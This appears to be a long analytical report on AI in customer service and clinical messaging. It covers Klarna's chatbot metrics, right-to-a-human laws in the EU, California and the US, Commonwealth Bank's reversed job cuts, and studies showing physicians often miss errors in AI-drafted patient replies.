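Kate Leggett, an industry analyst, blames the automation. She told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and of an AI that could not handle more complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off service representatives who knew the company well. "Laid off" doesn't fit easily with a workforce that was mostly outsourced and a headcount that fell by attrition. Her point about knowledge still holds, because Klarna loses an experienced agent's knowledge even if the agent's employer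 moves them to another client instead of dismissing them.

### What the satisfaction figures can show

Klarna's published results do not show the problem its chief executive described. In its first-quarter 2025 report, Klarna claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after the rollout, and in its third-quarter presentation it rated the assistant as equal to human agents, according to Customer Experience Dive.

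The "on par" claim is weak because the AI and the human agents probably don't get the same questions. Suppose human agents used to answer everything, and satisfied 90% of customers with simple questions and 75% of those with complicated ones. An AI then takes over all the simple questions and satisfies 75% of those customers. It scores the same as the human agents, who now answer only the complicated questions, but fewer customers with simple questions are satisfied than before.

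The claim that satisfaction did not drop would rule this out if Klarna compared all its customers before and after the rollout. Even then, serious trouble for a small group may not show up in an average. If 2% of customers have a disputed debt and their service becomes much worse, overall satisfaction barely moves.

Siemiatkowski has also cited a net promoter score of 73, which is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a company minus the percentage who would not. The score covers Klarna as a whole, and many of those customers have presumably never needed an agent. They can rate Klarna highly because they like paying in instalments, without ever having used the chatbot.

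The 25% fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since it comes closer to measuring resolution than containment. But it covers only the assistant's first month, so it misses customers who came back later. Klarna also reported the fall without the starting rate. The number of customers coming back could have fallen from 20 in every 100 to 15, or from four to three.

### Who answers when the AI does not

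The assistant handles easy questions, while human agents handle complicated ones and customers who ask for a person. Based on the launch figures, human agents were left with about 1.15 million chats a month, plus any that the AI started but could not finish.

Siemiatkowski said he hoped the pilot would attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers. Sacra also says Klarna recruits agents from among its customers because they already know the product. Klarna benefits because it can add agents when demand jumps without paying a large permanent staff through the quiet hours. If Klarna pays agents only for the time they are logged in, the agents bear the cost of those quiet hours.

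This way of staffing may not suit the work well. The AI handles the routine questions that new agents usually learn from, so part-timers get harder cases from their first day. Someone who works eight hours a week also needs five weeks to gain the experience that a colleague working 40 hours gains in one. Being a customer helps an agent know how to use the app, but not how to settle a dispute between a shopper and a store that says it never received the return. Agents also need the authority to waive a fee or cancel a charge.

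In mid-2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna would offer human support as a VIP service while AI handled easy questions, which fits poorly with his promise of a person for everyone. Sacra connects this with Klarna's existing paid memberships. Faster access for paying members would be an ordinary perk. But if it meant slow access for everyone else, the customers worst affected would include people disputing a debt they cannot afford, who are unlikely to buy a premium membership.

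### The right to reach a person

Klarna can withdraw its promise of a human agent at any time. Legislators in the European Union and California have now passed laws requiring something similar, and a bill in the US Congress would go further in some respects.

| | EU Directive 2023/2673 | California's AB 1609 | Keep Call Centers in America Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies from 19 June 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Bill, introduced in the Senate in July 2025 |
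| Who must comply | Firms that sell financial services to consumers at a distance | Businesses with over $500 million in annual US revenue, with exemptions | Businesses that provide customer service |
| What the customer can get | A person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards | An agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | A transfer to a person in the US |

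According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), EU member states had until 19 December 2025 to pass national rules, which apply from 19 June 2026. The directive covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for instance in an app. Under the article reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 16d Adequate explanations* (2023), the firm must explain the proposed contract, including its essential characteristics, free of charge before the customer signs. If the firm uses a chatbot or an automated adviser, it must provide a person when the customer asks for one.

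The right is weaker once the customer has signed, because the directive then grants it only in "justified cases", which it does not define. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023) describes it more broadly, as lasting through the contract and applying again at renewal. The European Parliament describes the right's purpose as helping consumers understand how the contract affects their finances. On that basis, a customer who cannot work out what a missed instalment will cost has a good claim to speak to a person, while one chasing a refund for returned shoes probably does not.

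Klarna's borrowers may gain less from the directive than other customers. Where EU law has separate rules on explaining a product, as it does for consumer credit, those rules take precedence over the directive. Rights over automated credit decisions are also separate. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* summarises Ireland's regulations as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot. That is accurate for someone choosing a product, but it could lead an existing customer to expect too much.

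California's law is much closer to what people usually mean by reaching a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), large businesses may not pass off a chatbot as a human. They must also make a good-faith effort to provide a human agent within 15 minutes of a request, or to book an appointment within one business day. After that, they must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

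The California law covers banks but exempts hospitals for nearly everything connected with care, including appointments and billing. The exemption is odd, because an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly warned that "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, is especially harmful in disputed transactions, debts and healthcare. The law also excludes services that have a free option, so it is unclear whether it protects a Californian who uses interest-free instalments and pays Klarna nothing.

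The bill became milder in the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an early version allowed five minutes rather than 15 and required a complaint process for customers who could not reach an agent. Business groups objected to the later version too. In a June letter, CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the rule or only one able to resolve the problem, and to let callbacks and appointments count. The final law accepts appointments. It defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service for the business, so a company could apparently comply by connecting a caller to someone who can only take a message.

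The federal bill concerns jobs as much as service. A business would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that the customer is dealing with an AI or with someone abroad. The customer could then ask for a person in the US, and the business would have to certify its compliance every year to the Federal Trade Commission, according to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025). Senator Gallego's office's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill* explains that the bill would also make employers that move call centres overseas ineligible for new federal awards. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) records its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill is still pending, but it will lapse if it isn't passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A separate Federal Communications Commission proposal on call centres would apply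 to communications providers, not banks.

Supporters of the federal bill point to a survey by the polling group Data for Progress, in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems more frustrating than human support. This is weak evidence about trust in bank chatbots, because the question covered phone systems in every industry and "automated" includes the old keypad menus as well as AI. The JD Power and Deloitte studies described earlier deal with banks, but they mostly measure whether the service worked, not whether customers trusted it. Trust probably varies with the task. A customer may be happy for a chatbot to read out her balance but still want a person when someone has emptied her account.

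A legal right to reach a person also changes how many agents a company needs, because the company must plan for its busiest hour as well as its average one. If 200 customers an hour normally ask for an agent and each call takes ten minutes, 34 agents can just about keep up. If a failed payment run pushes requests to 600 for one hour, the same agents answer about 200 in that hour, and the last caller waits roughly two hours. Keeping every wait within 15 minutes would take 80 agents for that hour.

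Workers who log in on demand, as in Klarna's pilot, could cover such a peak if enough of them were free. California's law allows the cheaper option of offering the other 400 customers an appointment for the next business day. That delay is tolerable for a customer asking about a late fee, but much less so for one who has just found a stranger's purchases on her account.

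## Commonwealth Bank's reversal of 45 job cuts

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the calls reaching its staff. It withdrew the cuts in August, after the staff's union disputed that calls were falling. The bank kept its staff because it had misjudged how many people it needed, a mistake any organisation could make when AI starts to answer its calls. Klarna, by contrast, began rehiring because its chief executive was unhappy with the quality of service.

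### The dispute

The voice bot went live on the bank's inquiry line in June 2025. According to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*, it identified callers, verified them and handled balance checks. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes it mainly as a call-sorting tool that worked out what each caller wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in late July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot. MPA, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that calls fell by 2,000 a week.

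Staff gave a different account. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders assigned to answer calls. The union said the bank would not share its call figures, so it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the cuts a few days before a hearing set for 25 August. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. Under Australian law, a job is redundant only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do it. The bank apologised and let the 45 people choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another job in the bank, and leaving with a payment.

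That statement does not mention calls. The fullest explanation is in *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to members, which reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months. The union wanted to win the dispute, and most of the evidence for rising calls comes from its members. Still, the bank would have had little reason to apologise and withdraw the cuts if its records had shown calls were falling.

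Both sides could have been right about the bot. If it handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more for other reasons, staff would have answered 1,000 more calls a week than before. The bank announced the cuts no more than about eight weeks after the bot's launch, which is very little time to separate its effect from ordinary changes in demand.

Brunskill's later article, *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*, cites an ABC News report that the AI increased the number of calls. This could have happened if customers called again after the bot failed to help them, but neither the bank's statement nor the union's notices establish that it did.

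### Why fewer calls don't free the same share of hours

Even if calls had fallen as the bank expected, it could easily have cut too many jobs. Bots tend to take the shortest calls, so they remove a larger share of calls than of work.

A hypothetical call centre receives 10,000 calls a week. Of these, 6,000 are simple and last four minutes each, and 4,000 are complex and last 12 minutes each. An AI then starts answering half of the simple calls.

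| | Calls before | Minutes before | Calls after | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calls | 6,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Complex calls | 4,000 | 48,000 | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| Total for staff | 10,000 | 72,000 | 7,000 | 60,000 |

Staff now take 30% fewer calls but work only 16.7% fewer minutes. Cutting the team by 30% would leave 50,400 minutes of staff time for 60,000 minutes of work.

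The bank's estimate looks doubtful by the same arithmetic. If each of the 2,000 calls would have taken an agent four minutes, the bot saved 8,000 minutes a week. That is the work of about five people, using the working hours assumed earlier for reviewers. The bot would have freed 45 people only if each call had taken about 34 minutes, which is far too long for a balance check.

The bot may also have saved time on calls that still reached an agent, because it had already identified the caller. Saving one minute on each of about 60,000 calls a week would account for the other 40 jobs. Information Age puts the bank's contact-centre staff at 2,400, so 60,000 calls would be only 25 a week each. The 45 cuts may therefore have been better justified than they appear from the 2,000 calls alone. But 45 people are less than 2% of 2,400, so a rise of about 2% in the centre's total workload would have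 been enough to make them necessary again.

Repeat calls reduce the saving further. In the example, if 300 of the 3,000 callers whose calls were automated ring back and each needs a 12-minute conversation with staff, that adds 3,600 minutes of work. The saving drops from 12,000 minutes to 8,400, or 11.7% of the original workload.

The remaining work also becomes harder. Complex calls used to fill two-thirds of the agents' time and now fill 80%, with fewer easy calls in between. Agents may slow down or need more breaks, and some customers will already be annoyed with the bot when they reach an agent. If each of the 7,000 remaining calls takes one minute longer, the saving drops to 1,400 minutes, less than 2%. A bot that identifies callers first would recover some of that time.

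Peaks matter because a call centre needs some idle time to keep queues short. If agents are busy 90% of the time and calls rise by 5%, agents are then busy 94.5% of the time and their spare time almost halves. In the standard mathematical model of a queue with random arrivals, the average wait grows by more than 80%. A bot that mostly removes balance inquiries in quiet hours does little to prevent these longer waits at peak times.

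Overtime and putting team leaders on the phones are sensible ways to get through a busy week, but they work less well for a rise in calls that lasts months. A team leader who is answering calls can't coach new agents, check their work, or check what the bot told customers.

### What the bank has done since

Commonwealth Bank kept the 45 jobs but continued to automate. Microsoft (2026), which built a messaging platform with the bank, reports that the messaging channel resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions from start to finish in May 2026. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026) restates this as nearly nine in ten customer conversations handled without human intervention. That is a stronger claim, because Microsoft's figure covers only self-service messaging and might include problems that employees solved by message.

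The largest reported loss of service jobs was overseas. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people working on the bank's chat service had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work, according to Brunskill. Many were contractors at a call centre near Johannesburg run by the outsourcing firm Nutun. One person familiar with the operation said the changes would save the bank tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank said it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres over six months.

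People Matters points out that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy rules in Australia's Fair Work Act. The union could use those rules to challenge the 45 job cuts in Australia, but it probably had no similar way to challenge the several hundred in South Africa. As with Klarna, counting only the bank's own employees would miss most of the service jobs that AI replaced.

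Most of the bank's 2026 job cuts reported in the press were in technology. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) gives the union's count of more than 1,000 jobs cut during the year and the bank's reply that over 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles. If both figures cover the same cuts, about half of those people stayed at the bank.

AI's share of these cuts is unclear. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reports that automation directly affected six positions in a round of about 120. The bank attributed 276 cuts in July partly to workflow automation. The Finance Sector Union, in *CBA accused of using fake redundancies to offshore more Australian jobs* (2026), objects that the bank was advertising similar jobs in India, where labour costs less. The bank denied the accusation.

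The bank has also put money into retraining and customer service. Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced a three-year, A$90 million programme that includes a portal showing employees other jobs that suit their skills and the training they would need. In June, the bank promised branch upgrades, shorter waits and more specialist help in *CommBank invests $140 million to unify customer experience* (2026). Customers should be able to start a task in the app and finish it by phone without repeating themselves. The bank wants people available for matters such as buying a home or responding to a scam, but it set no target for the number of agents.

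### How common such cuts are

In a survey described in American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026), only 3% of 206 bank executives, about six people, said AI had reduced the workforce at their firms. That figure may leave out some banks that had cut jobs. Only 28% said AI was making their firms more efficient, which is low enough to suggest that executives named its main effect rather than every effect.

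Many more executives expected significant job cuts within 12 months, 33% at large national banks and 30% at midsize and regional banks. These percentages don't measure how many jobs would be cut, and "significant" could mean very different things at different banks. HSBC is considering one of the larger plans, a restructuring that could remove 20,000 jobs over several years, about a tenth of its workforce, according to a Bloomberg report that American Banker cites.

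Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, asked more directly about customer service. In September and October 2025, it surveyed 321 service leaders worldwide in many industries besides banking.

| What service leaders were doing in response to AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Adding tasks to frontline agents' jobs | 85% |
| Moving agents into new roles within the service department | 75% |
| Reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who leave | 63% |
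| Laying off frontline staff, or planning to by early 2027 | 31% |

Gartner presents this as evidence that companies are redesigning jobs more than eliminating them. That is fair about layoffs, but almost two-thirds of the leaders were shrinking their frontline teams. The top two figures are also a poor guide to scale, since one extra task for one team is enough to count. The 31% combines actual and planned layoffs, so it is not comparable with American Banker's 3%. It is much closer to the share of bankers who expect cuts.

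Attrition is slower than layoffs, but it makes a wrong forecast easier to correct. If a fifth of agents leave each year and nobody replaces them, a call centre reaches the 16.7% reduction in the example above in about ten months. If calls start rising in the third month, the manager can resume hiring. Commonwealth Bank, which chose job cuts instead, had to apologise to 45 people, some of whom had worked there for decades.

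The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that Australia's four biggest banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. That total covers all kinds of work and doesn't separate cuts due to AI from those due to offshoring or ordinary restructuring. The 45 Commonwealth Bank cuts, though far fewer, drew attention because the bank had openly linked them to one AI system and the union could contest that link before a tribunal. Outsiders have much less to check when a bank gives vaguer reasons or lets staff numbers fall through attrition.

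### From answering customers to checking AI

Many call centres first used AI to help agents. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI and Worker Productivity* introduces an influential field study of this use, "Generative AI at Work", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. According to Futurum Group's *Study*, the researchers used data on 5,179 support agents whose employer introduced a ChatGPT-based assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant helped agents resolve roughly 15% more issues per hour, and inexperienced agents benefited most.

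An agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour spends 13% less time on each. In the example above, that would free about 9,400 of the original 72,000 minutes, not far short of the 12,000 freed by automating 3,000 calls. A person would still deal with every customer. The study is now mainly of historical interest for staffing because it tested an AI that helped agents, not one that answers customers by itself.

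In *Humans in the Loop*, MIT researchers Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied the use of generative AI at more than twenty companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. At some of them, service representatives had begun to oversee customers' conversations with a bot instead of holding the conversations themselves. The researchers found no significant layoffs associated with generative AI at these companies. Google helped fund the work, many of the interviewees were managers rather than the employees whose jobs had changed, and most of the companies were large and long established. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that bigger changes may come from new competitors that organise their work differently from the start.

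Most of the remaining agents will probably handle escalations. An agent who takes over from a bot has to find out what the bot has already told the customer, and perhaps correct it. At Commonwealth Bank, AI summarises the conversation for the agent and helps find the relevant policy, according to Microsoft. An accurate summary saves time. But if it leaves out that the customer has already reported a scam, the agent may waste several minutes or give the wrong advice, so agents also need the full transcript.

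Other staff do retrospective review, reading transcripts of conversations the bot finished alone to check whether the answer was correct and whether the bot should have passed the customer to a person. This creates few jobs unless the company reviews a large share of conversations. In the example, reviewing all 3,000 automated calls at four minutes each would take 12,000 minutes, which is all the time that automation saved. Reviewing a 5% sample would take 600 minutes, less than half of one person's week.

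Somebody also has to maintain the AI's knowledge base, the answers and policies it draws on. One technology company in the MIT study used a language model only to work out what a customer was asking. A simpler program then sent everyone with that type of question the same fixed reply. This makes the service predictable, but an outdated fee in a fixed reply misleads more customers than one agent's mistake would, because everyone who asks gets the wrong answer until someone corrects it. The person in charge of the knowledge base therefore needs the authority to withdraw an answer immediately.

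Experienced agents are well suited to this work, but may not want to do it if they expect the bot to replace them. The Australian Financial Review's *Commonwealth Bank Redundancies* (2025) reports that some of the bank's workers said they had not realised training a chatbot would lead to them losing their jobs.

The new jobs could be better or worse than the old ones. Armstrong and Shah compare operators in nuclear power, whose work is well paid and widely considered interesting, with people who mind automated machines in factories, who often earn less and whose jobs are harder to fill. Investigating why a bot keeps mishandling disputed payments is more like the nuclear operator's work, while reading transcripts all day is more like minding a machine, especially if the bot is usually right. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each transcript reads 90 a day, and if the bot's error rate is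 1%, she will find about one mistake a day at best.

Staying alert under those conditions is hard. The executive summary of *Humans in the Loop* suggests that employers should plant random errors and reward workers for vigilance. Employers can also use the planted errors to estimate what share of real ones a reviewer misses. Someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month is probably missing about two in five of the bot's own mistakes, provided that the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

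## AI drafts of replies to patients' messages

When hospitals use AI to answer patients' written messages, a member of staff usually reads each reply before it goes out. This ought to be safer than call-centre review, which mostly happens after a bot has answered the customer, because the reviewer can still stop a bad answer. But in a 2025 simulation, physicians who reviewed AI drafts missed about two-thirds of the serious errors in them.

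### From the portal to the reply

A patient portal is a website or app where patients can see their records and write to their clinic. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits also rose, so the messages don't seem to have replaced appointments.

Many hospitals now let the AI in their record system draft the answers. The process usually runs like this:

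1. A patient writes, for example, that her knee is still swollen a week after an injection.
2. The record system passes her message to a language model, along with standing instructions (the prompt) and parts of her record, such as her medicines and recent results.
3. The model's draft appears beside her message in the clinic's inbox.
4. A member of staff opens the message and starts from either the draft or a blank reply.
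5. That person edits the text and sends it, or discards the draft.

This is close to level A2 (human-confirmed execution) on Liu and Liu's scale.

Someone other than the patient's physician may review the AI draft. Many clinics collect messages in a shared inbox, or pool, where nurses and medical assistants answer what they can and pass the rest on. The errors caught in a draft can therefore depend on who reviews it. A medical assistant will notice a wrong appointment time but may not know that a swollen knee with a fever needs attention the same day.

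More than 100 health systems were using AI in clinicians' inboxes by 2025, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In the Eliciting Insights survey described earlier, 36% of health systems used AI to draft replies to patients' texts in 2026. Neither figure measures how many of the drafts clinicians send.

### Do drafts save time?

The first studies used models several generations behind today's. In 2023, researchers at Stanford followed 162 clinicians for five weeks, without a comparison group. The clinicians used about a fifth of the drafts and reported less burden and exhaustion, but they spent no less time on their messages. At UC San Diego, physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and sent replies that were about 18% longer. The longer reading time is not necessarily a problem, because a physician who checks a draft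 properly has to read it as well as the patient's message.

A later study in New York City ran from October 2023 to August 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its prompts, particularly among physicians. The AI also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. (Many messages need no answer, such as a patient's thanks.)

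Looking at those extra drafts can easily cancel the time saved. NYU researchers found that using a draft cut a clinician's response time by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Out of 100 messages, 20 get a reply. If clinicians use the draft for a fifth of those, or four replies, they save 80 seconds. Glancing at each of the 96 unused drafts for just under a second would use up the whole saving.

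The largest recent study comes from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, where researchers analysed 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced a drafting tool from Epic, a maker of record systems, in December 2024. After the rollout, patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply overall, but the wait was 29.5% shorter when a clinician used a draft. One press summary, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026), leads with the shorter wait, while another, *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), leads with the longer one.

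These results fit together only if the other replies became slower. If clinicians used drafts for a fifth of replies, the rest must have taken about 15% longer than before the rollout. Clinicians may have used drafts for easy messages they would have answered quickly anyway, and left the hard ones for later. Or the inbox may have become busier for reasons unrelated to AI. An observational study at one hospital can't separate these explanations.

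A shorter wait does not mean less work either. If a message sits in an inbox for six hours and takes three minutes to answer, halving the answering time would hardly change the turnaround. At Columbia, clinicians' after-hours work did not fall overall. Using a draft reduced the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points for test-result questions that arrived during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside working hours, perhaps because clinicians are more tempted to answer from home when they have a draft. Yesil notes that the after-hours results depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

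In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented a study of newer models that compared AI drafts with what physicians would write, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care physicians. The models were Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama, Aloe and Qwen, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes physicians' extra editing time to these faults.

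The comparison measures editing better than it measures quality. A busy physician may write two lines and leave out a warning that a longer draft includes. The draft would then count as needing work because it differs from the physician's reply, although it might be better for the patient. A missing follow-up question is more serious, because the right answer often depends on something the patient hasn't mentioned. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that accuracy improved by 33% and editing fell by 26% with a method called TADPOLE, so some of the problem lies in how hospitals set up the models.

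Editing time also depends on the subject. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages that interpreted clinical information took physicians the most time each, but changes to scheduling details took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital might therefore save more physician time by connecting the AI to the clinic's calendar than by giving it better medical knowledge. It should be most cautious about reducing the time physicians spend on clinical interpretation.

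### What 20 physicians missed

None of these studies measured whether reviewers catch a draft's mistakes. Biro and colleagues, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, tested this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 practising primary-care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 fictitious patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and could edit each draft before "sending" it.

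Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that five noticed the child's ketoacidosis, so the other 15 would have let that reply go out.

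epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal properly with each error.

| What the physician did with a faulty draft | Physicians out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 |
| Edited the draft but left the error in | 4 to 8 |
| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 |

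As the middle row shows, several physicians edited each faulty draft, perhaps to soften the tone or add a sentence, but left the dangerous part unchanged. A hospital that treats editing as proof of careful review would count all of these cases as successes.

Of the 20 physicians, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 said it reduced their mental workload and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. Their confidence is therefore a poor indicator of how well they were checking. These results also cast some doubt on the lower burden reported at Stanford, since work can feel lighter partly because people are checking less.

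The study was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The patients were invented, so the physicians may have taken less care than they would in their own clinics. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a far larger share than in a working system, and finding repeated mistakes may have made the physicians more suspicious.

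A bigger limitation is that all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Some of them might have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch, so the simulation can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. But a physician starting from a blank reply would have had no misspelled medicine name to overlook.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

A physician who writes a reply must first work out what is wrong with the patient. A physician who reviews an AI draft can skip that step, because the draft already contains an answer and the remaining task looks like proofreading. For example, a draft may give sound advice for a stomach bug when the child has something else. To find that error, the physician has to reread the parent's message and consider what else could cause the symptoms.

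Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses, including automation bias, fatigue and a tendency to accept a plausible explanation without looking for another. They add that most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the physicians less watchful. All of these probably play a part. The physicians missed the misspelling and the outdated vaccine advice about as often as the two emergencies, so the results don't neatly separate errors that require medical thinking from those that require careful reading. Many physicians apparently did not read the drafts closely enough to catch even an error in the text.

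Better models will make fewer errors, and reviewers may then pay less attention, but patients can still receive fewer faulty replies. As a hypothetical example, if 4% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch a third of them, about 27 in every 1,000 replies go out with an error. If a better model makes such errors in only 1% of drafts and reviewers become so complacent that they catch just a tenth, nine in 1,000 do. The human check adds little in the second case, where it stops only one faulty reply in every 1,000.

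Most of the solutions that hospitals and researchers have tried target the draft or the message rather than the reviewer's attention. The New York prompt changes and TADPOLE produce drafts that need less correction. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a separate test inbox where a team can try message tools without risk to patients or the live record system. A hospital could plant errors in such an inbox and measure how many its staff catch, as Armstrong and Shah suggest for other kinds of monitoring.

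Another approach is to have an AI sort messages by urgency before anyone reads a draft. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, tested six models on 1,303 portal messages, and that GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. One model that the health system ran on its own computers did about as well as the cloud models. Because the test included only 134 urgent messages, GPT-5's true miss rate could still be about 2%. Even that would be far lower than the physicians' miss rate on the clot and the ketoacidosis, although the two tests used different messages and tasks.

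An urgency flag would work best if the system also withheld the draft reply. A physician who sees a warning and no draft has to think about the patient, whereas one who also sees a reassuring draft about stomach bugs may settle on a judgment somewhere between the two. The flag must also not appear on most ordinary messages, or staff will learn to ignore it.

A medically accurate reply can still breach confidentiality if someone other than the patient reads it. Parents often write from a teenager's portal account, and a reply that mentions the teenager's contraception could reveal it to them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 recognised 76% of messages written by someone other than the patient. It disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A reviewer who checks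 only for medical accuracy would not catch such a disclosure.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their health. The notice must appear at the beginning of a written message and throughout an online chat, and must be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments, billing or other clerical matters.

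The law exempts a message from the notice requirement if a licensed or certified health-care provider has read and reviewed it. Most portal replies therefore need no notice, even if the clinician sends the AI's draft word for word. If an unlicensed clerk sends a clinical draft without that review, the patient should get the notice.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A clinician who approves a draft takes responsibility for it, as physicians have long done with letters their assistants write. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician involved, because they would have to label any drafts they sent without a clinician's review. If nearly every message carried the same notice, patients would soon stop reading it.

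The simulation suggests that messages can meet the exemption's "read and reviewed" requirement and still contain errors. In California, all 360 messages that the 20 physicians sent would probably have qualified, because a licensed physician had opened and approved each draft. At least 52 of them contained one of the four errors. The recipients of those messages would not have been told that AI wrote the text and would have had no particular reason to question it. The law does not set a minimum review time or require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

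Whether a notice would have protected those patients is less clear. A parent who knows that an AI drafted the reply might call the clinic, or might assume that the physician had checked it. Without a notice, patients can't reliably tell who wrote a message. The systematic review includes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of replies written by GPT-3.5 but only half of those written by physicians. Replies from newer models are presumably harder to identify.

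Making the exemption depend on how well the hospital's reviewers perform could improve it. A hospital could plant errors in a small share of drafts and keep the exemption only while its reviewers catch most of those errors. This would take some clinician time, and the hospital would need to take great care to intercept every planted error before it reached a patient. But it would test the exemption's assumption that a reviewed message is safer than an unreviewed one.

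### What patients want

Two recent US polls suggest that patients care a great deal about human review. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), published on 29 October, reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Gallup's poll followed in November.

*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that attitudes vary with the task. For translating health information, 52% of respondents accept AI with human review and another 26% accept it without. Roughly half or more are open to AI explaining medical information or analysing scans and test results if a person reviews its work. For insurance decisions, 46% want no AI, and 5% would let it decide alone.

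In Pew's survey, 60% of respondents would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that over half of adults are comfortable with AI making such decisions if a clinician can review and override them. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because "relied on" suggests that the doctor follows the AI's decisions, while Gallup's question specifies that a clinician can overrule them.

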